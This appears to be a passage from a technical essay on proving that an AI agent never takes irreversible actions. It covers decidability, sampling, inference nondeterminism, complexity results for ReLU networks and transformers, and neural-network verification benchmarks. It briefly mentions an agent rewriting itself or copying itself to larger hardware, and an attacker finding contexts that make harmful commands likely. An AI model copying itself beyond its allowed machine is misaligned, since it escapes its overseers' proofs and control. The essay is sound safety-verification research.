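*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, warns that putting such a network in an agent loop may destroy decidability, because the loop may never halt. It proposes a counter that forces the loop to stop, preferably within a limit closer to 2⁸⁰ steps than to 2^1,000,000. A forced stop is useful if a judge has to assess a final output, but the theorem about irreversible actions concerns every state along the way, so the agent doesn't have to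 halt. The careful policy in the toy example never halts, and the search still proves it safe.

### What the newer impossibility papers assume

In a reply to Melo and colleagues, Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can decide whether any fixed, finite system is safe, but argues that two broader questions are undecidable. One is whether a property holds on every possible finite hardware configuration. Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem implies that no procedure can decide this in general. But this question puts no upper limit on the size of a configuration. If a developer promises safety only on machines with at most one terabyte of storage, the promise covers a finite set of machines, and a search can check them all.

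He also considers systems that modify themselves. He proves that, for certain rules of self-modification, no algorithm can determine for every program whether its safety status will survive the next change. He infers that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate. This doesn't follow on one bounded machine, because the agent's code and weights are data on the disk, so every version it could turn itself into is already among the machine's states. The argument is stronger if the agent can move to larger hardware, since a proof about the original machine then no longer applies. A specification could address that by making it unacceptable for the agent to copy itself elsewhere.

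*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) combines two impossibility results. One of them, an undecidability result, applies only to systems that can simulate any Turing machine. Agarwal states that deployed language models with fixed context windows and finite precision cannot do this, and that the relevant obstacle for them is running time.

The companion result is that no procedure can certify behaviour over an infinite range of inputs after examining finitely many of them. Agarwal's example is a classifier that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number exceeds a threshold θ. The classifier counts as acceptable if θ is at most 0.05. If no test input falls between 0.04 and 0.06, the tests can't distinguish an acceptable classifier with θ = 0.04 from an unacceptable one with θ = 0.06. This argument is sound for testing, but it doesn't apply to a verifier that can read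 the weights, because that verifier can look up θ and compare it with 0.05.

Agarwal derives a trilemma from the two results: no method can be sound, fast, and complete (able to certify every safe system) at once. A proof about one agent requires only soundness, because any agent that a sound method certifies is safe, even if the method rejects many other safe agents.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) claims to prove that perfect alignment is unattainable. The proof assumes that the AI system is universal, in Turing's sense, and subject to incompleteness. The paper's experiments don't test this claim. They measured how readily other participants changed the opinions that language models expressed in debates on ten ethical topics.

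*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) defines safety differently. A safe system is one that never makes a false claim, and a trusted system is one that people assume to be safe. The paper proves that a safe and trusted system can't match humans on every task. The proof constructs a program that runs the system on the question of whether the program always halts, then loops forever if the answer is yes and halts otherwise. A safe system can't answer yes, because the answer would be false. The program therefore halts, and anyone who trusts the system can prove that it does, but the system itself has to abstain. Abstaining doesn't delete anything, so the theorem is compatible with an agent that never takes an irreversible action. Panigrahy and Sharan also say that their result may not hold under looser definitions of safety and trust.

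### The appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem

Tegmark and Omohundro give another argument that such proofs exist. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem for first-order logic, in which quantifiers range over individual objects. The theorem guarantees a proof of any statement that is true in every structure satisfying the axioms. They reason that, because computers have finitely many states, a safety property without a proof must have a violation, which a powerful AI system might find.

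Their conclusion is right for a finite machine with a full formal description. But the completeness theorem alone does not establish it, because a statement can be true of the intended machine and false in another structure that fits the same axioms. If memory is unlimited, the axioms have to describe the natural numbers, and Gumbau Mezquita notes that first-order logic cannot do this uniquely. Some structures satisfy all the axioms but contain extra "numbers". In such a structure, the program that searches for a contradiction can find one at a step whose number is not an ordinary number. The statement that it never finds one is then true of the real program but false in that structure, so the completeness theorem does not imply that the statement has a proof.

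The argument does work if the machine is finite, because the axioms can then list every state and transition. Any structure that fits these axioms is a copy of the machine, so a property that is true of the machine is true of every such structure and therefore has a proof. The search shows the same thing more directly.

Neither argument limits how long the proof can be. Tegmark and Omohundro infer danger from the absence of a proof, but in practice people only know that nobody has found one, which is much weaker evidence of a violation.

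### Sampling and the meaning of "never"

So far the policy has given one definite action for each context. Drawing tokens at random rules out an absolute guarantee about any command that the model can spell, because no token's probability is zero. The reason is the softmax function, which turns the network's score z for each token into a probability:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature T controls how strongly the highest scores dominate, but an exponential is always positive, so every token has a nonzero probability. At T = 1, a token that scores 20 points below the top token is about two billionths as likely. Halving the temperature reduces that ratio to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

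A long command isn't necessarily much less likely than a short one, because one improbable token can be enough to make the rest of the command likely. Suppose the model is about to list a folder but instead draws the token for "delete", which had a probability of two in a billion. That token is now part of the context, and the network may assign a high probability to a file name coming next.

Real computers use pseudo-random generators, which calculate their numbers from an internal state. Hydari and Iqbal point out that once the generator's state, the weights, the context, the decoding procedure and the numerical environment are fixed, each step is a deterministic function. The generator also has finitely many states, so the finiteness argument still holds. But a deployed agent may start from any of these states, so the theorem must cover them all. A particular generator might never produce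 some dangerous sequence of numbers, but a proof that relied on this would fail as soon as someone changed the generator.

The simplest of several ways to restore a meaningful guarantee is greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token and breaks ties by a fixed rule.

A developer who wants some variety can cut off the unlikely tokens by setting their probability to zero. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p. The search must then follow every token that remains at each step. A cutoff makes it possible for the theorem to be true but doesn't guarantee it, because a harmful token may remain. With k = 40, for example, the rule keeps 40 tokens even where only one is sensible. Top-p keeps fewer tokens when most of the probability is on a few of them, but more when the probability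 is spread out.

Masking prevents a model from producing specified tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax. This works well if an action can be written in only a few ways. But on a command line, an agent can destroy a file by deleting it, overwriting it, moving another file on top of it, or writing a script that does any of these. The mask would so have to assess whole actions, which would make it a gatekeeper. Melo and colleagues propose something similar, a judge function that replaces any output it rejects with an approved one. They regard defining the judge as the main difficulty.

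The remaining option is to keep plain sampling and prove a bound on the probability of harm. Small probabilities add up over many actions. If each action has a one-in-a-billion chance of being irreversible and the agents running the model take 100 million actions between them, the chance of at least one such action is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^100,000,000 ≈ 0.095,

or about 10 per cent. This calculation treats the actions as independent. Adding up the individual chances gives a limit of exactly 10 per cent without that assumption. After a billion actions, the independent calculation gives about 63 per cent. To keep the total below 1 per cent for 100 million actions, the bound for each action would have to be one in ten billion.

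That bound has to hold in every permitted context, not just on average over ordinary use, because an attacker may find a context in which the harmful command has a probability of one half. An attacker who can repeat the attempt will probably succeed within two or three tries.

### Models that give different answers to the same input

Greedy decoding should make the output depend only on the context, but on many servers it doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces the problem to rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

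A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result because of rounding, so the token scores for one user's request can vary slightly with how busy the server is. If two tokens have almost the same score, this can change which one scores higher.

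Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight gave it as "New York City".

For an agent, the difference could be between two commands. The policy now depends on other people's traffic as well as the context c, so it can no longer be written as π(c). *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change the output. A proof for one hardware set-up may therefore not hold for another, even with identical weights.

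One solution is to make the server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the time for a fixed workload rose from 26 seconds to 42, or about 62 per cent. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, with an average slowdown of 34.35 per cent. This version also lets users set a seed for each request, which makes sampled outputs repeatable too.

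The alternative is to accept the variation and prove the theorem for every token that rounding might put first. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) provides some evidence that this would add few branches to the search. It compares a small model's top choices when the model runs alone and in a batch of 32. Batching changed 62 of 32,640 choices. In all 62, the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart before the change, and only 4.3 per cent of all steps were that close. A proof that covered both tokens at each near-tie would remain valid if rounding swapped them.

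But 0.05 is a measurement from one model in one number format, and a proof needs a limit that rounding can never exceed. Testing at only one input length can also make a server look perfectly repeatable when it isn't. In another of their tests, batching had no effect on inputs of 512 tokens at any of three batch sizes, but on inputs of 384 tokens it changed the gap between the leading scores at about 54 per cent of steps for batches of 8 and 16.

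Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no changed choices in 32,640 steps when they used higher-precision 32-bit numbers, which uses roughly twice the memory and computation. They also trained models to widen the gap between their two highest scores, which reduced the number of changed tokens by 35 per cent on a set of mathematics problems. The remaining changes occurred at the same score gaps as before, so this training makes changed commands less frequent but doesn't rule them out.

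## How hard the proof is in the worst case

Complexity theory can measure how hard it is to verify a network, as it does for reversibility. It can show that any method that always gives the right answer must be slow in some cases, but its results don't predict how long a particular proof will take.

The class P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a program can check in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP has a polynomial-time translation into it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The standard example is 3-SAT. Its input is a logic formula made of clauses, such as "X or Y or not Z", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause.

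### Networks built from ReLU units

A ReLU unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network of these units scores the command "delete", and the machine deletes a file if the score is 3 or more. Proving the network safe means proving that no permitted input gives a score of 3 or more. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that the opposite question, whether some permitted input produces a specified output, is NP-complete.

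They were right, but their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues proposed guessing an input and running the network on it. But inputs are real numbers, and Katz and colleagues didn't show any limit on how many digits the guess might need. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is active (passing its total on) or inactive (giving 0). Once those choices are fixed, the network is a set of linear equations and inequalities, which linear programming can solve in polynomial time.

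To show that the problem is NP-hard, they translate a formula into a network. Their example is

(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃).

The network has an input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and three kinds of parts:

- not(x) = 1 − x
- or(x, y, z) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z), which is 0 if all three inputs are 0 and 1 if at least one of them is 1
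- and, which adds up the outputs of the clauses

If only X₂ is true, every clause gives 1 and the output is 3. If all four variables are false, the first clause gives 0 and the output is 2. An output of 3 means the formula is satisfied.

However, the network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. If every input is ½, the three inputs to each "or" add up to 1.5, so every clause gives 1 whether or not the formula can be satisfied. Katz and colleagues added a part to exclude such inputs, but it let through everything between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange use

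bool(x) = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which equals 0 only when x is 0 or 1, and they require it to be 0 for every input. The network can then produce the required outputs exactly when the formula has a solution.

Restricting the network's design does little to help. Sälzer and Lange showed in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) that the problem is NP-hard for networks with a single layer of ReLUs, and also for networks whose weights and constants are limited to three values, one negative, one zero and one positive.

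A harmful input is short evidence that a network is unsafe, because anyone can check it by running the network. Evidence of safety may have to be much longer. If every safe network had a proof of polynomial length that a program could check in polynomial time, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. So some safe networks probably have no short proof of safety in any formal system.

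### Transformers

Language models are transformers, networks in which each position in the text can draw on information from other positions through a mechanism called attention. Attention computes a score for each pair of positions. Ordinary transformers turn these scores into weights with the softmax function, so each position draws at least a little on every position available to it. Theorists often study hardmax attention instead, which uses only the highest-scoring position, or the average of the positions that tie for highest. Unique hard attention always uses a single highest-scoring position and breaks ties by a fixed rule, either always taking the leftmost or always taking the rightmost.

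*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines how hard it is to determine whether a given transformer, which reads a text and either accepts or rejects it, accepts any text. For an agent, "accept" could mean choosing a forbidden token. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) answers the same question for transformers with unique hard attention. The results involve the complexity classes NEXPTIME, which contains the problems whose proposed solutions a program can check in exponential time, and EXPSPACE, which contains those that a program can solve with an exponential amount of memory.

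| Attention | Arithmetic | Input length | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardmax | Exact, or with precision that grows with the input | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Any class that includes the row above | As above | At most n tokens, with difficulty measured relative to n | NP-complete |
| Any class that includes the first row | As above | At most n tokens, with difficulty measured relative to the number of digits in n | NEXPTIME-complete |
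| Softmax or hardmax, with position codes that repeat | Fixed number of bits | Unlimited | In NEXPTIME |
| Hardmax, with any position codes | Fixed number of bits | Unlimited | Decidable and NEXPTIME-hard |
| Unique hard attention | Fixed number of bits | Unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete |

The second and third rows describe the same problem and the same procedure, which is to guess a text of at most n tokens and run the transformer on it. The second row measures running time against n, while the third measures it against the number of digits in n, which is only seven when n is a million. The second measure is fairer for a developer who runs the model on texts of that length anyway. By that measure, the question of whether some context makes the model output a particular short command is in NP. This upper bound holds for softmax too, as long as running the model takes polynomial time.

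The EXPSPACE result depends on very long inputs. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct a transformer that reads a text divided into numbered cells, such as 0000a#0001b#0010a#. At each #, it compares the cell with the previous one, checking that the number has gone up by one and that the two letters are allowed to be next to each other. The numbers have N binary digits, so each row has 2ᴺ cells before the numbering starts again. The transformer also looks back to the most recent cell with the same number, which is in the same column of the previous row, and checks that those two letters are allowed in adjacent rows.

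The rows can then record the successive steps of a computation that uses 2ᴺ cells of memory. The transformer accepts a text only if the text correctly records a finished computation. Determining whether the transformer accepts any text therefore requires determining whether the computation can finish.

Such a transformer can be small and still accept only extremely long texts. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct a family in which the transformer's size grows polynomially with N while the shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2ᴺ) symbols. For N = 5 that is more than four billion symbols, so a model limited to a million tokens could never receive such a text. The result suggests that proofs covering inputs of any length can be very hard, but it applies much less to a model with a fixed context window.

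Neither paper proves that the problem is hard for models that use softmax, as deployed models do. Softmax probably doesn't make the problem easy, because it puts nearly all the weight on one position when the scores are far apart, but the papers' constructions rely on a hard choice of position. Bergsträßer and colleagues also assume that the computer always adds numbers in the same order, and many servers don't.

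### Adding the machine

The theorem about an agent also covers the machine the agent acts on, and every bit in the machine's description doubles the number of possible states. A folder of 40 files, each present or absent, has 2⁴⁰ states, or about a trillion. Recording whether each file has a backup adds one bit per file and raises the number to 2⁸⁰.

The network's own state multiplies this number. The calculation is simplest for a recurrent network, which carries a fixed list of numbers from one token to the next. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that a network whose list has D numbers of k bits each has at most 2^(kD) states. With a machine of M bits, there are up to 2^(kD + M) pairs of network state and machine state. For ten 8-bit numbers and the folder with backups, that is 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸. A transformer can look back at the whole context instead of carrying a fixed list, so the number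 of bits in the context replaces kD.

Like the step-counting simulation described earlier, a search can store only the current pair and a step count, rather than all these pairs at once, and guess each incoming message. This puts the problem in PSPACE if a program can compute each step with polynomial memory, because a theorem by Walter Savitch shows that removing the guessing at most squares the memory. The problem is also PSPACE-hard, even if the network only issues the same command forever, because the machine by itself can carry out any computation that fits in its memory.

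Limiting the number of actions makes the problem easier. If an agent stops after 500 actions, a harmful run consists of at most 500 steps and the messages that arrived during them. Anyone with the model and the environment model can replay it, so the question is in NP again. Without a limit, the first harmful action may come only after exponentially many steps, for instance when a counter on the disk reaches its maximum.

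### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness alone does not prove that a problem takes exponential time. Proving that requires a further assumption, usually the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) of Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi. ETH states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. Sälzer and Lange's one-layer network for a formula with n variables and m clauses has only 2n + m ReLUs, so under ETH the worst-case time to verify a network must grow exponentially with its number of ReLUs.

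ETH is false. In October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm that solves 3-SAT faster than the hypothesis allows, with a proof in Lean. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it independently, with an algorithm whose core an internal Claude model found without human input. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains OpenAI's result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, the running time is

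2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. With base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, it would be about 0.97n for a million variables. The algorithm has no practical use at any realistic size. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with this running time is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in any computer's memory.

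NP-completeness therefore no longer supports the claim that verifying a network takes exponential time, but nobody has shown that it takes less. Fortnow points out that the algorithm gives nothing new for other NP-complete problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The same is probably true of network verification. A formula that describes a network's arithmetic needs variables for the intermediate bits of each multiplication and addition, so it may have thousands of variables for every ReLU. Even with a slightly better exponent, solving a formula that large would take longer than trying every combination of active and inactive ReLUs.

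A polynomial-time method for verifying all ReLU networks exists if and only if P equals NP, which is still an open question. Even if P doesn't equal NP, the time needed might grow more slowly than an exponential.

The EXPSPACE result doesn't depend on either question. The space hierarchy theorem proves that some problems solvable with exponential memory can't be solved with polynomial memory. Any method for an EXPSPACE-complete problem must therefore use exponential memory in the worst case, and filling that memory takes exponential time. Bergsträßer and colleagues say that the problem needs double exponential time, but this claim rests on unproved assumptions.

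The unconditional result applies to inputs of unlimited length. For an agent with a fixed context window and a fixed disk, the problems are in NP or PSPACE, and nobody has proved that either class contains a problem that takes more than polynomial time.

### From the worst case to one network

People solve large instances of NP-complete problems every day. The leading programs for solving logic formulas use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). They try values for the variables, and when these lead to a contradiction, they add a clause that rules out the same mistake elsewhere in the search. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat CDCL. Proofs about neural networks can also be easier than the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks with 300 ReLUs, which have up to 2³⁰⁰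 combinations of active and inactive units, because their program could ignore many of the units during the search.

A worst-case theorem covers an infinite family of networks, but a developer wants a proof about one. Formally, the problem is trivial for any single network, because some program simply prints the right answer. In practice, the developer has to find out which answer is right, and how hard that is depends on the network's weights.

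One feature that could make a network easier to verify is that the permitted inputs leave few ReLUs undecided. If x and y are between 0 and 1, for example, ReLU(x + y − 3) is always inactive, and the verifier can replace it with 0. If 280 of 300 ReLUs are settled this way, at most 2²⁰ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs remain, so the verifier has to solve at most about a million linear programs. Sälzer and Lange prove more generally that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

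A wide safety margin would also help. If the token that begins a harmful command always scores at least 20 points below the top token, a verifier can overestimate its relative score by 19 points and still prove that greedy decoding never picks it. A crude over-approximation of the network can then be enough. If the margin is sometimes 0.01, the estimate has to be nearly exact.

A whole agent is easiest to verify when its policy depends on very little of its context. The careful policy in the earlier toy example depends only on its previous action, so a proof has to cover five possibilities for the memory (no action yet, or one of four actions) rather than 85. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of transformers that can't maintain enormous counters, since their hardness proof needs such counters. They already have one example, in which each position attends only to earlier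 ones and attention always breaks ties in favour of the leftmost. The problem's complexity then drops to NEXPTIME.

A general-purpose language model's ability to follow instructions can make the proof harder. Suppose a developer gives the model a logic formula and tells it to delete an archive if the user's message satisfies the formula. If the model checks the formula correctly, proving that it never deletes the archive means proving that the formula has no solution, which can be easy or very hard depending on the formula. Real instructions are rarely this contrived, but the example shows that the difficulty of the proof depends on the model's instructions as well as its weights.

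A verifier can also avoid the worst case by sometimes returning no answer. The hardness theorems apply to methods that must answer correctly for every network, and Sälzer and colleagues note that the existing methods for transformers aren't designed to do that. A sound but incomplete method is enough if developers can train a model that it can verify.

Progress in automated mathematics makes proofs easier to find, but it doesn't make the shortest proof any shorter. Fortnow recalls that in 2022 he failed to imagine that AI models would, within five years, be finding the proofs of his theorems as well as filling in the details. If there is a proof of manageable length for a particular agent, an AI system may well find it. If the shortest proof has more steps than any computer could store, no prover can write it down, and the developer would have to change the model or prove something weaker.

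## What experiments have proved about neural networks

Programs that prove properties of trained networks mostly combine two techniques. Bound propagation works out, layer by layer, a range that each number in the network must stay within. Case splitting divides the problem into smaller parts when those ranges are too wide to settle it. A network with two ReLU units is enough to show both:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

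Suppose x₁ and x₂ can be any numbers from 0 to 1, and the machine deletes a file if f goes above 1.5. We want to prove that the machine never deletes a file.

### Bounds and cases

The simplest ranges are intervals. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of the second, so f lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The true maximum is 1 because the two units are never positive at the same time, which the intervals can't express because they bound each unit separately.

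Splitting the inputs by the sign of x₁ − x₂ proves the property. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second unit is 0 and f = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. Otherwise the first unit is 0 and f = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the property always holds.

Suppose a network adds up the outputs of n such pairs of units, each with its own two inputs. The true maximum of the sum is n. With interval bounds, a pair contributes 1 if its sign is settled and 2 if it isn't, so a verifier that bounds the whole sum proves a maximum of n only after settling every sign. That takes 2ⁿ cases, which is 1,024 for ten pairs and more than a billion for thirty. These pairs don't interact, so checking them one at a time would take only 2n cases. But the later layers of a trained network mix the units together, and because verification is NP-complete, no known shortcut works for every network.

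Better bounds mean fewer cases. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe a method called CROWN, which bounds each unit by a linear formula instead of a fixed range. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Applied to f, this gives

(x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1,

because the inputs cancel, so CROWN proves the property without any splitting. It isn't always this lucky. If we add ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) to f, the true maximum is still 1, but the linear formulas give 2. The verifier then has to split on the signs of both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1, which makes four cases.

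Loose bounds get looser with depth. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin used plain intervals for some of the middle layers of a few small networks. This made no measurable difference to the final bounds in a two-layer network, but it changed them by up to about 6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one. The bounds were still sound, but very little can be proved with bounds that are off by that much.

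The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, tunes the slopes of the linear formulas and then splits the problem into cases, processing many of them at once on a graphics processor. Memory is a common limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights, before the verifier stores any bounds.

### From aircraft networks to the 2026 competition

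The 300-ReLU networks that Katz and colleagues verified in 2017 belong to ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each of the 45 networks has about 13,000 parameters (weights and constants), takes five numbers describing the aircraft's situation, and scores five possible advisories. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each of 186 questions about these networks.

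ACAS Xu is still one of the benchmarks most similar to the theorem about an agent, because its properties cover whole ranges of situations. Most other benchmarks concern local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input never change the network's answer.

The competition has run every year since 2020 and is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. In 2026 the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions, with an average time limit of about 141 seconds per question. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 questions, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second with 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so writing a competitive verifier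 no longer takes years.

The 94 per cent reflects the choice of questions more than it reflects networks in general, because the people who propose a benchmark choose networks and time limits that give verifiers some chance, and the competing teams vote on which benchmarks go into the main track. A harder test, described in the same report, gave α,β-CROWN 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers, with 1,000 seconds for each question. The verifier ran out of time on 5 per cent of the questions overall, and on 14 per cent for the worst network.

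Those six classifiers were also specially trained to be easier to verify, which lowers accuracy. One of them sorts small colour photographs into ten classes. When its developers trained it to withstand changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value, it classified 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, and the verifier proved that 66.0 per cent of the test images would be classified correctly under any such change. With training for changes of up to 8/255, the figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. A developer who wanted a provable language model might also have to accept lower accuracy, though nobody has measured this effect at that scale.

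The table compares some of the competition's networks with a language model of moderate size.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that one question covers |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges for five flight measurements |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | One 32 × 32 image, with each colour value changed by at most 1/255 |
| Image generators, some with transformer parts | 500,000 to 68 million | Narrow ranges for five numbers |
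| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | One photograph, with changes to between one and all 150,528 colour values |
| Llama 3.3 70B, for comparison | 70 billion | For the theorem about an agent, any text that fits in the context |

Llama has about 500 times as many parameters as VGG16 and about 900,000 times as many as the vision transformers. The difference in inputs is probably harder to overcome than the difference in size. A single proof can cover all of the roughly 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images that are possible when each of the 3,072 colour values in a small image can stay the same or move one step up or down. But these images are almost identical, so the ranges start out narrow and many of the ReLUs never change state. Text has no equivalent of a slightly different colour, and replacing one token with another can reverse the meaning of a command.

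One of the competition's benchmarks does involve language. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list, for instance to detect whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The task is to determine whether the small network gives the right answer everywhere in a box that contains the lists for a sentence and some paraphrases of it. A proof of this does not cover the language model itself, or any paraphrase whose list falls outside the box.

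### Transformers and real language models

Attention is difficult to bound because the softmax makes the weight on each position depend on the scores of all the others. A verifier typically knows a range for each score and needs the lowest output that these ranges allow. In *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi show how to compute this minimum exactly. It occurs when the positions with the smallest values have their highest possible scores and the rest have their lowest. The verifier therefore sorts the positions by value and finds the best place to split the list. With 100 positions, it has to try 101 splits instead of 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of high and low scores.

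The experiments used small attention networks that read images of handwritten digits. In one task, the network had to tell 0 from 1, with each image cut into 16 patches. The share of correctly classified images that the verifier could certify against brightness changes of up to 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 20.3 to 77.8 per cent. With all ten digits, the share was only 1.2 per cent.

In a separate test on synthetic data, the method certified fewer cases as inputs grew longer: 18 per cent with 4 positions, 0.7 per cent with 16, and none with 32 or more. Part of this decline comes from the test itself, because the average safety margin left under the strongest attacks also fell, from about 0.25 with 4 positions to about 0.01 with 128. Still, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no method can do better if it uses only the separate range of each score. A tighter verifier would have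 to track how the scores vary together, which takes more memory and time.

Researchers have started to apply these methods to parts of real language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives certified bounds on attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. Computing the bounds for the first layer takes about a second per sample.

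In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study the simpler networks that researchers train to imitate parts of a language model, so that people can understand what those parts do. They proved limits on how far such a network can differ from the part of GPT-2 it imitates. Retraining one network with the verifier's bounds as part of the training goal lowered its proven limit by about 90 per cent, so training for provability can help here too.

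These results are not a proof about GPT-2 as a whole, because Ladner and Althoff verify each layer separately. They write that the verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". They take the range of inputs to each layer from examples of paraphrased sentences, but a full proof would have to cover every input that the earlier layers could produce.

Replacing a single word in a sentence with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next token 21 per cent of the time. A specification that required the same prediction for every synonym would therefore be false, so no verifier could prove it. A specification that forbids only certain commands requires less and might be true.

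### Proofs based on understanding the network

Bound propagation doesn't require understanding how a network does its task. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether such understanding could make proofs shorter in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 very small transformers, each with one attention layer and no ReLU layers, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs.

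Gross and colleagues then worked out how the models find the largest number. The attention weight on a number grows about 3.4 times for each increase of one, so most of the attention goes to the larger numbers, and the model copies whichever number gets the most. They used this to write 102 procedures for proving a minimum accuracy, and measured the length of each proof by the amount of arithmetic needed to run the procedure.

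The longest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs. A much shorter one uses the fact that the attention layer outputs a weighted average. For example, if the model is right on every input made up of 40, 7 and at most one of 5 and 12, it must also be right on the input 5, 12, 40, 7, where 40 is the largest number and 7 is the last. The procedure therefore only has to consider inputs with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the model with simple approximations based on the explanation, and assume the worst about the rest.

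| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| At most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Explanation used throughout | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Explanation plus the roughest approximations | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first and loses less than five percentage points. But those points matter for a claim that something never happens, because they leave about 790,000 inputs on which the proof doesn't rule out a mistake.

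The method went no further because small errors accumulated. One important part of the model is a product of several matrices, each close to a very simple pattern. Gross and colleagues tried replacing each matrix with its pattern and bounding the leftovers. The leftovers are small and look like random noise, so in practice they mostly don't reinforce one another. But a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination, which was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the accuracy bound was worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the noise stays small. The accumulation would be much worse in a large model. If each layer could double an error in the worst case, 80 layers could multiply it by 2⁸⁰.

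They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens, which would no longer be proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses compact proofs to grade explanations of a network, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound.

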